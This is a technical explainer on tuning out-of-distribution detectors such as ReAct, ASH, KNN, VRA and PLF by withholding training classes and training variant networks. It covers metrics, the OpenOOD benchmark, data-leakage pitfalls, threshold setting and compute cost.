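# Tuning Out-of-Distribution Detectors on Withheld Training Classes

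## Out-of-distribution detectors and the parameters that need tuning

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier assigns every picture to one of the classes it was built for, even if the picture shows something else. A detector paired with the classifier scores each picture on how much it differs from the training data and flags those that differ most, so that people who depend on the label, such as drivers or doctors, know not to rely on it.

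Nearly all out-of-distribution detectors have parameters that need tuning. They can be tuned on a sample of unfamiliar inputs, but nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. One remedy is to withhold some of the training classes, retrain the network on the rest, and tune the detector to flag inputs from the withheld classes.

### From a photograph to class probabilities

Take a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Layer by layer, the network turns the pixels of a photograph into lists of numbers. The list that leaves the next-to-last layer is the feature vector $z$, which has 512 entries in a ResNet-18, a common network of modest size. The last layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class. This gives ten numbers,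 the logits: $f = Wz + b$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The ten probabilities always add up to one, with no entry for "none of these". If the input is a photograph of a bus, the wheels and windows will probably raise the logits for truck and automobile. Softmax then divides all of the probability among the ten classes, even though none of them is correct.

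Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because it depends only on the differences between them. With three classes, logits of 6, 4 and 1 give the leading class a probability of about 88%, and logits of 2, 0 and −3 give it exactly the same probability.

The features are another cause. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, compared the features of familiar and unfamiliar pictures in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The average activation was nearly the same across features for familiar pictures but varied far more for unfamiliar ones, with sharp positive spikes in a few features. The last layer multiplies those spikes by its weights, which can produce a large logit for a class unrelated to the picture.

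### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same source and the same classes as the training data. For the CIFAR-10 network, another truck image from the same collection is ID. Any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD).

The bus is OOD because its class is new, and this kind of change is called semantic shift. It is near-OOD because a small photograph of a vehicle closely resembles the training data. A close-up of a house number is far-OOD because it clearly differs from the training photographs in content and texture, and detectors usually catch it more easily.

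An automobile in a snowstorm is harder to classify as ID or OOD, because the class is known and only the conditions have changed. This is called covariate shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts such pictures as ID because a blurry dog is still a dog and the network should label it as one. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*, a study of identifying radio transmitters from quirks in their signals, would flag the snowy car because the network's answer may be unreliable. Flagging the car is a mistake only under the first convention, so an error rate on shifted data means little unless the reader knows which convention the tester followed.

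### Reshaping, score and threshold

The detectors discussed here work on a trained network and do not change its weights. A function $g$ reshapes the feature vector $z$, and a score $s$ maps the result to a single number. The detector flags the input as OOD if $s(g(z)) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold, and otherwise accepts it as ID. The classifier can still use the original features to predict labels, so reshaping need not reduce its accuracy.

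The usual score is the energy, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020:

$$E = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c}$$

Familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits and therefore lower energy. The two sets of logits with identical softmax outputs have energies of −6.13 and −2.13, so by this score the second input is more likely to be OOD. Many authors flip the sign so that high scores mean ID. Some versions divide the logits by a temperature, but researchers normally fix it at 1, which leaves no parameters to tune.

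The energy score is vulnerable to spikes. A spike that raises a logit lowers the energy, which makes an OOD input look in-distribution. Most of the reshaping functions below are meant to undo this effect.

Choosing $\tau$ takes only ID data. The common practice is to set it where the detector accepts 95% of them.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives twenty ID photographs the suspicion scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and gives four OOD photographs the scores 10.5, 18.5, 25 and 30.

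AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input. The four OOD and twenty ID photographs form 80 pairs. The OOD photograph at 10.5 outscores ten of the ID photographs, the one at 18.5 outscores eighteen, and the other two outscore all twenty. The OOD photograph therefore scores higher in 68 of the 80 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 85%, compared with 50% for chance.

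FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Here a threshold of 19.5 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID photographs. It also accepts the OOD photographs at 10.5 and 18.5, so FPR95 is 50%. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still accept half of the OOD inputs at this threshold.

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) defines FPR95 this way, with ID as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive. Taken literally, their definition gives the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. That is a different number, so it is worth checking the code before comparing figures across papers.

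### Five detectors, from one parameter to seven

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), Mondal, Xie and colleagues tested tuning on withheld classes with five detectors: ReAct, ASH, KNN, VRA and PLF.

ReAct clips every feature at a ceiling $c$:

$$g(z) = \min(z, c)$$

Its one parameter is the ceiling, which Sun and colleagues express as a percentile of the feature values on ID data. The choice of percentile had a large effect on their ImageNet results. Averaged over four OOD test sets, FPR95 was 58.41% without clipping, 31.43% with the ceiling at the 90th percentile, and 41.51% at the 80th. At the 65th it was 74.62%, considerably worse than without clipping.

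ASH targets small features instead of large ones. It finds the $p$-th percentile of the input's own features and sets everything below that value to zero. ASH-B, the variant used in the 2026 tests, then sets every remaining feature to $S/n$, where $S$ is the sum of the features before pruning and $n$ is the number that remain. The single parameter $p$ therefore controls both how many features remain and how large each becomes.

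*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) separates the effects of pruning and scaling. Pruning alone made AUROC fall steadily as $p$ rose, and ASH performed between pruning alone and scaling alone. Djurisic and colleagues, however, got a modest gain on ImageNet from pruning 60% of the features and doing nothing else. Both sets of results point to scaling as the main source of the improvement. The best $p$ also varies by dataset. For ASH-B, it was 65 on ImageNet and 95 on CIFAR-10.

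KNN does without the energy score. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale each feature vector to length one and measure its distance to the $k$-th nearest vector among the training data:

$$s(z) = \lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $\hat z$ is the scaled vector and $\hat z_{(k)}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A large distance suggests that the input is OOD. If $k is very small, a single unusual training image can make an OOD input appear in-distribution. If $k$ is very large, the $k$-th neighbour falls outside the local neighbourhood and into other classes. The best-performing values of $k$ were 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes.

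VRA treats low, middling and high features differently:

$$g(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } z < \alpha \\ z + \gamma & \text{if } \alpha \le z \le \beta \\ \beta & \text{if } z > \beta \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is the threshold below which features are set to zero, $\beta$ is a ceiling like ReAct's, and $\gamma$ is the boost for features in between. *VRA* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) calls this three-parameter version VRA+ and uses the name VRA for the version without the boost. The 2026 tests used all three parameters under the name VRA.

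PLF, short for piecewise linear function, comes from Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It joins three straight segments:

$$g(z) = \begin{cases} y_{\text{start}} + (y_1 - y_{\text{start}})\,z/z_1 & \text{if } 0 \le z < z_1 \\ m_1 (z - z_1) + y_{\text{end}} & \text{if } z_1 \le z < z_2 \\ m_2 (z - z_2) + y_2 & \text{if } z \ge z_2 \end{cases}$$

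PLF starts at $y_{\text{start}}$ and rises or falls linearly to $y_1 = y_{\text{end}} - \Delta y$ at the breakpoint $z_1$, where it jumps by $\Delta y$ to $y_{\text{end}}$. Its slope is $m_1$ between $z_1$ and $z_2$, where it reaches $y_2 = m_1 (z_2 - z_1) + y_{\text{end}}$, and $m_2$ beyond $z_2$. The breakpoints are quantiles of the size of the ID features. The parameter $q_1$ sets $z_1$, and the gap $\delta$ sets how far $z_2$ lies above it. PLF therefore has seven parameters. It reduces to ReAct when it starts at zero, has no jump, and has slopes of 1, 1 and 0 on its three segments. With a suitable jump, it becomes VRA without the boost.

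PLF implementations should use the sign of the jump from the 2025 definition, because the 2026 paper prints $y_1 = y_{\text{end}} + \Delta y$, which turns the upward jump into a drop.

The 2026 paper searched these ranges:

| Detector | Parameters | Search range |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | ceiling $c$ | within the range of the ID features |
| ASH | percentile $p$ | the valid percentiles |
| KNN | neighbour number $k$ | 1 to 500 |
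| VRA | quantile for $\alpha$ | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| | quantile for $\beta$ | at least 0.10 above that for $\alpha$, up to 0.99 |
| | boost $\gamma$ | 0 to 5 |
| PLF | $y_{\text{start}}$; $y_{\text{end}}$; $\Delta y$ | −5 to 0; 0 to 5; 0 to 5 |
| | quantile $q_1$; gap $\delta$ | 0.1 to 0.8; at least 0.10, with $q_1 + \delta$ up to 0.99 |
| | slopes $m_1$; $m_2$ | 0 to 5; −5 to 5 |

### Why ID data cannot settle the parameters

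ReAct's ceiling can't be chosen from ID photographs alone. For any ceiling, there is a threshold $\tau$ at which the detector accepts 95% of them, so this acceptance rate can't be used to compare ceilings. A good ceiling leads the detector to accept fewer OOD inputs at that threshold than a bad one does, and ID photographs carry no information about how many it will accept.

Choosing the clipping percentile by classification accuracy with the clipped features requires only ID data, but it leads to the wrong choice. In the ImageNet experiment of Sun and colleagues, accuracy was highest at the 99th percentile, where FPR95 was 44.57%, and slightly lower at the 90th, where FPR95 was 31.43%.

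Xu and colleagues put the point in a formula. They looked for the reshaping function that widens the gap between the average ID feature and the average OOD feature while changing ID features as little as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[(g(z)-z)^2\big] - 2\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[g(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[g(z)]\big)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. Written as an integral over $z$, the expression can be minimised at each value of $z$ separately, and setting the derivative to zero gives

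$$g^*(z) = z + \lambda \cdot \frac{p_{\text{in}}(z) - p_{\text{out}}(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of feature values in ID and OOD data. Where a value is commoner in OOD data the function pushes it down, and where it is commoner in ID data the function pushes it up. The ID density is easy to estimate from the training set. The OOD density is exactly what nobody has.

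Xu and colleagues estimated the ID and OOD densities from a random 1% of the ID and OOD data, and the resulting function gave near-perfect detection. A small sample of the right OOD data therefore comes close to solving the problem, at least on benchmarks where the sample and the test inputs come from the same source.

VRA and PLF are guesses at the shape of this unknown function, and tuning them amounts to guessing the OOD density. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi describe, for a related objective, how the best shape depends on the distributions of ID and OOD features. If both are Gaussian, the best shape resembles ReAct. If the OOD features instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, it resembles VRA. PLF can imitate either shape, but Mondal and Sundaramoorthi warn that a more flexible function may overfit the tuning data.

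In practice, researchers have often tuned detectors on whatever data was available. For ImageNet, ReAct and VRA both used images of pure random noise, and *Catalyst* (2026) still tunes its clipping percentile on ID photographs with noise added.

### The OpenOOD benchmark and its tuning sets

OpenOOD is the standard public benchmark for these methods. Version 1.5, from Zhang and colleagues, pairs each of four ID datasets with fixed OOD test sets. It also supplies a tuning set of ID and OOD examples for choosing a detector's parameters.

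| ID data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from TinyImageNet, in 20 classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from TinyImageNet, in 20 classes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |
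| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |

The CIFAR benchmarks divide test sets into near and far by content. TinyImageNet is near because it consists of small pictures of objects, as CIFAR does, while the far sets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes. ImageNet has no clear boundary of that sort because its 1,000 classes are so varied, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. "Near-OOD" on ImageNet therefore means "difficult in practice", and citing the low scores there as evidence that resemblance to the training data causes difficulty would be somewhat circular.

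The ID half of the tuning set is 1,000 images for CIFAR and 5,000 for ImageNet-1K. OpenOOD tries a range of settings for each detector and uses the one with the best AUROC on the tuning set for the final test. This was more rigorous than the approach in several earlier papers, which had chosen parameters on the test data. Doing so makes results look better than they are. OpenOOD instead keeps the classes in its tuning and test data apart.

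However, OpenOOD separates its tuning and test images only by class. The tuning images for CIFAR come from TinyImageNet, which is also a near-OOD test set, and those for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which is also a far-OOD test set. A detector is therefore tuned on the same kind of images that appear in one of its tests. Someone deploying a detector in a hospital has no such images to tune on, so OpenOOD's figures are better read as results under favourable conditions than as a forecast of performance in deployment.

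Even with the tuning procedure fixed, no detector performs best on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 against near-OOD data, KNN reached an AUROC of 90.64% and ASH only 75.27%, but on ImageNet-1K, ASH reached 78.17% and KNN 71.10%.

### Changing the tuning set changes the ranking

In the February 2026 paper, Mondal and colleagues tuned several detectors on different OOD sets from OpenOOD while keeping the test sets fixed. They used a DenseNet-101 and a ResNet-18, and recorded the mean and spread of FPR95 on each test set. The spread was often wide enough to change which detector performed best.

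In the benchmark with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, VRA came last of the five detectors when tuned on noise images, with an AUROC of 71.82% (plus or minus 9.74). When tuned on withheld classes, it came third, with 86.22%. KNN's AUROC barely changed, from 89.55% with noise to 89.60% with withheld classes. This difference is roughly what one would expect from the number of parameters. KNN has only one integer to tune, and its score depends mainly on the geometry of the training features, while VRA can fit its function to noise and then perform badly on photographs. However, the number of parameters cannot be the whole explanation, because the choice of ReAct's only parameter, a ceiling, was enough to ruin its performance on ImageNet.

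A published ranking of detectors therefore reflects both the detectors and the data used to tune them. For example, a claim that PLF beats ReAct is hard to interpret without knowing what each was tuned on.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), which is less directly relevant, reports searching hundreds of settings for some detectors (between 210 and 695 for KNN, depending on the network) and choosing the best setting separately for each type of artefact in the OOD images. This is a fair way to compare detectors at their best, but it assumes that the best setting may differ between artefacts, and it requires knowing in advance which type of artefact will appear.

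## The procedure, from withholding classes to a working detector

The procedure needs only the classifier's training set and a few reserved images of the same classes. Mondal and colleagues described it in their 2026 paper on tuning without given OOD data, and Mondal and Sundaramoorthi later called it SHOT, short for simulated hold-out tuning. It produces detector parameters, such as a ceiling for ReAct, for use with the full network (the classifier trained on all the classes). The developer trains the other networks only for tuning and can delete them afterwards.

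For a training set with $n$ classes, the steps are:

1. Draw $M$ classes at random and withhold them.
2. Train a variant network from scratch on the remaining $n - M$ classes.
3. Sample $S$ tuning sets, each with images of the remaining classes as ID examples and images of the withheld classes as OOD examples.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are $N$ draws, each with its own variant.
5. Search for the parameters that detect withheld classes best on average over all $N \times S$ tuning sets.
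6. Use those parameters in the detector on the full network, and set its threshold.

Mondal and colleagues run steps 1 to 5 for several values of $M$ and keep the value that does best on freshly sampled tuning sets. Their algorithm returns the tuned parameters and has no step for setting the threshold.

### Drawing classes and training variants

On CIFAR-10 with $M = 2$, the draw might select deer and ship. The developer then removes all deer and ship images from the training set, renumbers the other eight classes, and trains a variant with eight logits instead of ten. The feature vector still has 512 entries, because its length depends on the architecture and not on the number of classes. A reshaping function tuned on the variant can therefore run unchanged on the full network.

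The variant should have the same architecture and training recipe as the full network. Otherwise its features may differ for reasons unrelated to the missing classes, and the parameters will suit the variant rather than the full network. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues train for 100 passes through the data with stochastic gradient descent, a momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of 0.0005 and batches of 128 images. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls along a cosine curve.

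Training starts from random weights. This is slower than continuing from the full network, but the full network's weights already encode what deer and ships look like, so a deer would not really be OOD for a network that started from them.

The deer and ship photographs now serve as unfamiliar inputs. Mondal and colleagues expect them to be hard examples because they come from the same collection as the other photographs and may closely resemble them. For the next draw, the developer puts them back, withholds two other classes, such as cat and truck, and trains another variant.

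A dataset with few classes allows few different choices of which classes to withhold. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi had six classes of radio signal, each a combination of a transmitter and a recording day. They withheld two at a time and trained six of the fifteen possible variants.

### Building balanced tuning sets

The withheld classes are usually a minority, so an ordinary sample contains few of their images. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reserve 1,000 of the official test images for tuning, or roughly 100 per class. With deer and ship withheld, about 800 of these images are ID and 200 are OOD. On CIFAR-100, withholding five classes gives about 950 ID images and 50 OOD images.

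Mondal and colleagues even out the numbers by adding training-set images of the withheld classes, which is legitimate because the variant did not train on them. Withholding two CIFAR-10 classes provides 10,000 such images.

The effect of the imbalance depends on the metric the search optimises. On the CIFAR-100 sample, a detector that accepted everything would have 95% accuracy. AUROC compares ID and OOD images in pairs, so it does not have this bias, but it is noisy when one group is small. With 50 OOD images, each accounts for 2% of the result. Adding withheld images reduces this noise but discarding ID images does not, so a developer who tunes on AUROC should balance the groups by adding images.

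Mondal and colleagues do not report the size of their tuning sets, the number of sets per variant ($S$), or how many candidates they tried in the search. Anyone repeating the study has to choose these values.

### What the double average steadies

With AUROC as the measure, the quantity to maximise is

$$A(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \text{AUROC}\big(d_\phi;\, f_i,\, I_{ij},\, O_{ij}\big)$$

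Here $\phi$ stands for the parameters and $d_\phi$ for the detector that uses them. The $i$-th variant is $f_i$, and $I_{ij}$ and $O_{ij}$ are the ID and OOD halves of its $j$-th tuning set.

The inner sum averages over tuning sets for a single variant. This makes the result depend less on which images are sampled, since one sample may happen to contain many deer in thick fog. The outer sum averages over variants, which makes the result depend less on which classes are withheld. A ceiling that works well for detecting deer and ships may work badly for cats and trucks.

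The two sums do not contribute equally. Suppose a candidate's AUROC varies between draws with a standard deviation of $\sigma_a$, and between tuning sets within a draw with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. If the draws and samples are independent, the variance of the double average is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NS}$$

Increasing $S$ shrinks only the second term. If $\sigma_a$ is 4 percentage points and $\sigma_e$ is 2, ten variants with one tuning set each give a standard error of 1.4 points, while one variant with 200 tuning sets gives 4.0 points. Adding variants therefore reduces the standard error more than adding tuning sets, although it takes a lot of compute and adding tuning sets takes almost none.

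A developer who can score the whole pool of images can drop the inner sum for AUROC and compute it once per variant. Every ID–OOD pair is equally likely to appear in a random subset of a fixed size, so the average AUROC over many subsets approaches the AUROC of the whole pool. This shortcut doesn't work for FPR95, because FPR95 depends on where the 95% threshold falls in each subset.

The printed method contains a slip that matters in code. Mondal and colleagues call the quantity in the double average a loss, suggest negative AUROC or FPR95 for it, and write that they minimise it, but their pseudocode takes the argmax, the parameters with the *largest* value. Using negative AUROC with the argmax would select the worst detector in the search range. The intention is clear from their appendix, which describes the objective as maximising AUROC. Code should therefore maximise AUROC, or minimise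 either negative AUROC or FPR95.

It is also easy to get the sign of the score wrong. In their description of KNN, Mondal and colleagues use the *negative* distance to the $k$-th neighbour, so a high score means ID, while the energy score as defined earlier is high for OOD inputs. If the AUROC function uses the opposite convention, an AUROC of 85% comes out as 15%, and the search again moves towards the worst parameters. An average AUROC well below 50% probably means the sign is wrong.

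### A worked example with three ceilings

Suppose a developer compares three ceilings for ReAct on two draws, with these invented AUROC values:

| Ceiling | Draw 1: deer and ship withheld | Draw 2: cat and truck withheld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85th percentile | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 90th percentile | 0.86 | 0.82 | **0.84** |
| 95th percentile | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The developer chooses the 90th percentile because it has the best average. With only the first draw, the developer would have chosen the 95th percentile, which performs worst of the three on the second draw.

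The second draw is harder for every ceiling. The first two ceilings both lose 0.04, so their order stays the same, but the 95th percentile loses 0.14, which changes the result. The outer sum accounts for this kind of disagreement between draws, where one candidate loses much more than the others.

Each entry in the table is an average over tuning sets. The 0.88 might come from four sets with values of 0.91, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88, and the 0.86 above it from values of 0.85, 0.87, 0.85 and 0.87 on the same four sets. On the second set alone, the 90th percentile would have performed better.

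In this example, mistakenly taking the argmax of the losses would select the ceiling with the lowest AUROC. The three average losses are −0.78, −0.84 and −0.81, so argmax would pick −0.78 instead of the smallest loss, −0.84, which belongs to the 90th percentile.

### Searching for the best parameters

Trying many candidates takes little computation once the variants exist. The detectors don't change the network's weights, so the developer can run each tuning image through its variant once and store the features. To test a candidate for an energy-based detector, the developer reshapes the stored features, multiplies them by the variant's last-layer weights and computes the energy. The developer can reuse the same variants and stored features for every detector that works on features from the same layer.

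A developer can try a few dozen ceilings for ReAct and all 500 values of $k$ for KNN. PLF has too many combinations for this, since ten values for each of its seven parameters make ten million. Mondal and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation for all five detectors, but note that any other search method would work.

Bayesian optimisation builds a fast statistical model of the objective and uses it to decide what to try next. In their paper on PLF, Mondal and colleagues describe a version built with the scikit-optimize library. The developer first measures the AUROC of randomly chosen parameters, then fits a Gaussian process to the results. This model gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. An acquisition function uses both to propose new candidates, some near the best found so far and some where the model is still uncertain. The developer tests these in small batches, updates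 the model and repeats.

That version tunes on one network and one fixed set of ID and OOD images. Under SHOT, each candidate instead runs on all $N$ variants, and the search receives only the average. If a parameter is a quantile, the developer has to compute the corresponding feature value from each variant's own ID features. A ceiling at the 90th percentile might be 1.0 on one variant and 1.2 on another.

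The winning average AUROC tends to be slightly too high because it is the best of many noisy values, especially when the search covers seven parameters. It therefore can't replace a test on separate data.

### Tuning for "seen before" instead of "known class"

A network usually fits its training images better than new images of the same classes. The ResNet-18 of Zhang and colleagues labels 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while networks of this kind typically label almost all their training images correctly. Their logits also tend to be larger on training images, which lowers the energy.

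If the ID half of the tuning set comes from the variant's own training images, it differs from the OOD half not only because its images belong to known classes, but also because the variant has already trained on them. Parameters that rely on the second difference will score well in tuning but are useless in deployment, where every input is new. They may lead the detector to flag a new photograph of a truck as OOD even though trucks are a known class.

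The problem is most extreme with KNN. If the ID tuning images are in its index of training features, each one's nearest neighbour is itself, at a distance of zero. With $k = 1$, every ID image scores zero and almost every withheld image scores higher, so AUROC is about 100%. The search would choose $k = 1$ even if it performed badly on new images. Mondal and colleagues do not report the values of $k$ they selected, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

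Evidence from text classification suggests that reusing ID data distorts detection scores. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, studied classifiers that sort messages to a chatbot by what the user wants. They compared reusing the validation messages used to tune the classifier with setting a third of those messages aside. One of their scores was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a message lies from the nearest class centre, allowing for the spread of the class. On one set of banking queries, this score's AUROC was 99.3% on the reused validation data and 94.2% on the test data. With a separate hold-out, the figures were 92.3% and 94.1%.

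The energy score did not show this inflation, with 90.0% on the reused data and 92.3% on the test data. This is mildly reassuring about ReAct, ASH, VRA and PLF, which rely on energy. But Khosla and Gangadharaiah reused data from tuning the classifier, and images used to train a network's weights could have a stronger effect.

A score based on cosine similarity reached a perfect AUROC on the reused validation data for all seven datasets. Khosla and Gangadharaiah attribute the gap between validation and test data to slight overfitting. Another, simpler cause of the perfect figures is probably that the score compares each message with the validation messages, so a reused message can match itself, as in the KNN example.

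It is unclear whether Mondal and colleagues avoided this trap. In their pseudocode, the ID tuning images come from the same set that trains the variant. But in a footnote, they describe balancing the sets with "tuning and training data" from the withheld classes, and stress that the network has not seen these images. The phrase implies that the tuning images are separate, and the OpenOOD protocol they follow supplies a separate set from the official test set. They also state that the ID images for the rival methods in their comparison are validation data. They most likely used held-out ID images for SHOT too, but they don't say so.

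If they did make this mistake, their published results are probably not inflated, because they measured performance on separate test images. The selected parameters would just be worse than they could have been. The ambiguity is more serious for someone repeating the procedure, because following the pseudocode means making the mistake.

The remedy is to reserve some images of every class before training anything. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. A developer could use 4,600 for training and reserve 200 for tuning and 200 for the threshold. With deer and ship withheld, the tuning sets would then draw on these images:

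| Part of the tuning set | Source | Images |
|---|---|---|
| ID | reserved tuning images of the eight remaining classes | 1,600 |
| OOD | reserved tuning images of deer and ship | 400 |
| OOD | training images of deer and ship | 1,200 |

The variant has not trained on any of these 3,200 images, and each half contains 1,600. KNN's index should contain only the training images of the eight remaining classes.

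The developer can also test for the trap by scoring the variant's training images and reserved images of the same classes, then computing the AUROC between the two groups as though the reserved images were OOD. A value near 50% means the detector scores the two groups alike. A value of 65% would mean that much of its apparent skill on contaminated tuning sets could come from recognising training images. The developer should run this test with the tuned parameters, because tuning may have fitted them to this difference.

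A developer can still tune the detector safely even if the full network has already trained on every available image, because the variants are trained from scratch and their training can leave out the reserved images. Only setting the threshold then requires new in-distribution (ID) data.

### Moving the parameters to the full network

After the search, the developer discards the variants' weights and applies the selected parameters to the features of the full network. This assumes that parameters suited to a network with eight classes also suit one with ten. The assumption could fail if, for example, the full network's features are larger or smaller than the variants'.

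Transferring the ceiling as a percentile instead of a raw number solves much of this problem. In their ImageNet experiment with a ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues report feature values of 0.72 at the 80th percentile, 1.00 at the 90th and 1.50 at the 95th. Suppose the search finds that the 90th percentile is the best ceiling for a variant whose features run larger, so that its 90th percentile is 1.50. On the full network, 1.50 is the 95th percentile, where FPR95 was 35.39% instead of the 31.43% at the 90th. If the variant's features run smaller and its 90th percentile is 0.72, that number is the full network's 80th percentile, where FPR95 was 41.51%. Transferring "the 90th percentile" gives the full network a ceiling of 1.00 in both cases.

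Results on different networks give some support to this approach. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile for the ResNet-50 and reused it for a smaller network, MobileNet-v2, where ReAct lowered average FPR95 from 62.39% to 45.02%. They also used it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 fell only from 35.60% to 32.91%. A quantile corrects for differences in scale, but the best quantile may still differ between networks because the relation between ID and OOD features may change too.

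Xu and colleagues define VRA's two thresholds as quantiles because different features have different distributions. Mondal and colleagues first used raw breakpoints for PLF and later switched to quantiles, arguing that suitable raw ranges are hard to transfer between architectures, datasets and feature dimensions.

Several parameters are still raw numbers, including VRA's boost $\gamma$ and PLF's three vertical values, $y_{\text{start}}$, $y_{\text{end}}$ and $\Delta y$. If features on the full network are twice as large as on the variants, a boost of 0.5 has half the relative effect. In the SHOT tests, Mondal and colleagues also appear to search ReAct's ceiling as a raw value. A developer could instead search for the ceiling's percentile, and express the boost and vertical values as multiples of a typical ID feature value, such as the 90th percentile. This removes one way for the transfer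 to fail, though nobody has reported whether it improves SHOT's results.

ASH's percentile is taken over the features of a single input, so it needs no conversion. KNN's $k$ also carries over reasonably well if the full network's index has as many images per class as the variants' indexes. If the developer builds the full network's index from only a tenth of the training images to save memory, the 50th neighbour is much further away than it was in tuning, and a $k$ of 5 is a closer equivalent.

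### Setting the threshold on fresh ID data

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so maximising it does not produce one. The threshold has to come from the full network, because the scores shift when the number of classes changes. If every logit is zero, the energy is −2.08 with eight classes and −2.30 with ten. Differences in the size of the features and weights also shift the scores.

The withheld classes cannot help at this stage, because deer and ships are known classes for the full network and their images are ID again. When Mondal and colleagues tune PLF on given OOD data, they then calibrate the threshold on the scores of the ID and OOD validation examples. A developer using SHOT has only ID data for this step, which is enough to set the threshold. The average FPR95 on the variants gives a rough idea of how many OOD inputs the detector will accept.

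The developer runs the reserved threshold images through the full network and the tuned detector, sorts the scores, and sets $\tau$ so that 95% of the scores fall below it. With 2,000 images, $\tau$ lies just above the 1,900th-lowest score. The other 100 images would be false alarms, as should about 5% of future ID inputs, provided they come from the same source.

This estimate is more accurate with more images. The standard error of the acceptance rate is about $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / m}$ for $m$ independent images, which is 2.2 percentage points with 100 images, 0.7 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 2,000. With 100 images, a detector meant to reject 5% of ID inputs could easily reject 8%.

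The full network must also not have trained on these images. Detectors usually score training images as more clearly ID than new ones, so a threshold based on them is too strict and rejects more than 5% of new ID inputs. In another test, on banking queries, Khosla and Gangadharaiah left about a quarter of the categories out of training and treated them as unknown. With the cosine score, overall test accuracy was 36.3% when they set the threshold on reused validation data and 83.6% when they used the separate hold-out. AUROC was about 90% in both cases, so it did not reflect the problem. With the energy score, accuracy was almost the same either way, at 82.5% and 82.4%.

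Images used to choose when to stop training are not entirely fresh either. Zhang and colleagues use the same validation images to tune detectors and to select the best saved version of a network. This is convenient for a benchmark, but a developer with enough data should set the threshold on images used for neither task.

The 95% acceptance rate is a convention. At that rate, a system that receives 10,000 ordinary images a day raises about 500 false alarms, so its operators may prefer 99%, even though the system would then miss more OOD inputs. If they know the rate in advance, they can tune the detector to minimise the share of OOD inputs accepted at that rate. Mondal and colleagues minimised FPR95 in some of their PLF experiments and maximised AUROC in others. FPR95 better reflects how a detector operates, but is usually noisier because it depends heavily on the few ID images near the threshold.

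### What the procedure costs

Nearly all the cost comes from training the variants. Mondal and colleagues used the following draws:

| ID data | Classes withheld ($M$) | Draws for each $M$ | Variants | Equivalent full trainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 10 | 50 | 35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 to 40 in steps of 5 | 10 | 80 | 62 |
| ImageNet-200 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 3 | 12 | 10.5 |
| ImageNet-1K | 50 to 300 in steps of 50 | 5 | 30 | about 25 |

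The last column adjusts for the smaller training sets. A variant with 20% of the classes withheld has about 20% fewer images, so training it for the same number of passes takes about 80% as much compute as training the full network. Together, the 50 CIFAR-10 variants take about as much compute as 35 full trainings.

Each architecture needs its own variants, because variants of one cannot provide features for another. Mondal and colleagues tested ImageNet-1K with both a ResNet-50 and a MobileNet-v2. With 30 draws for each, that comes to 60 variants.

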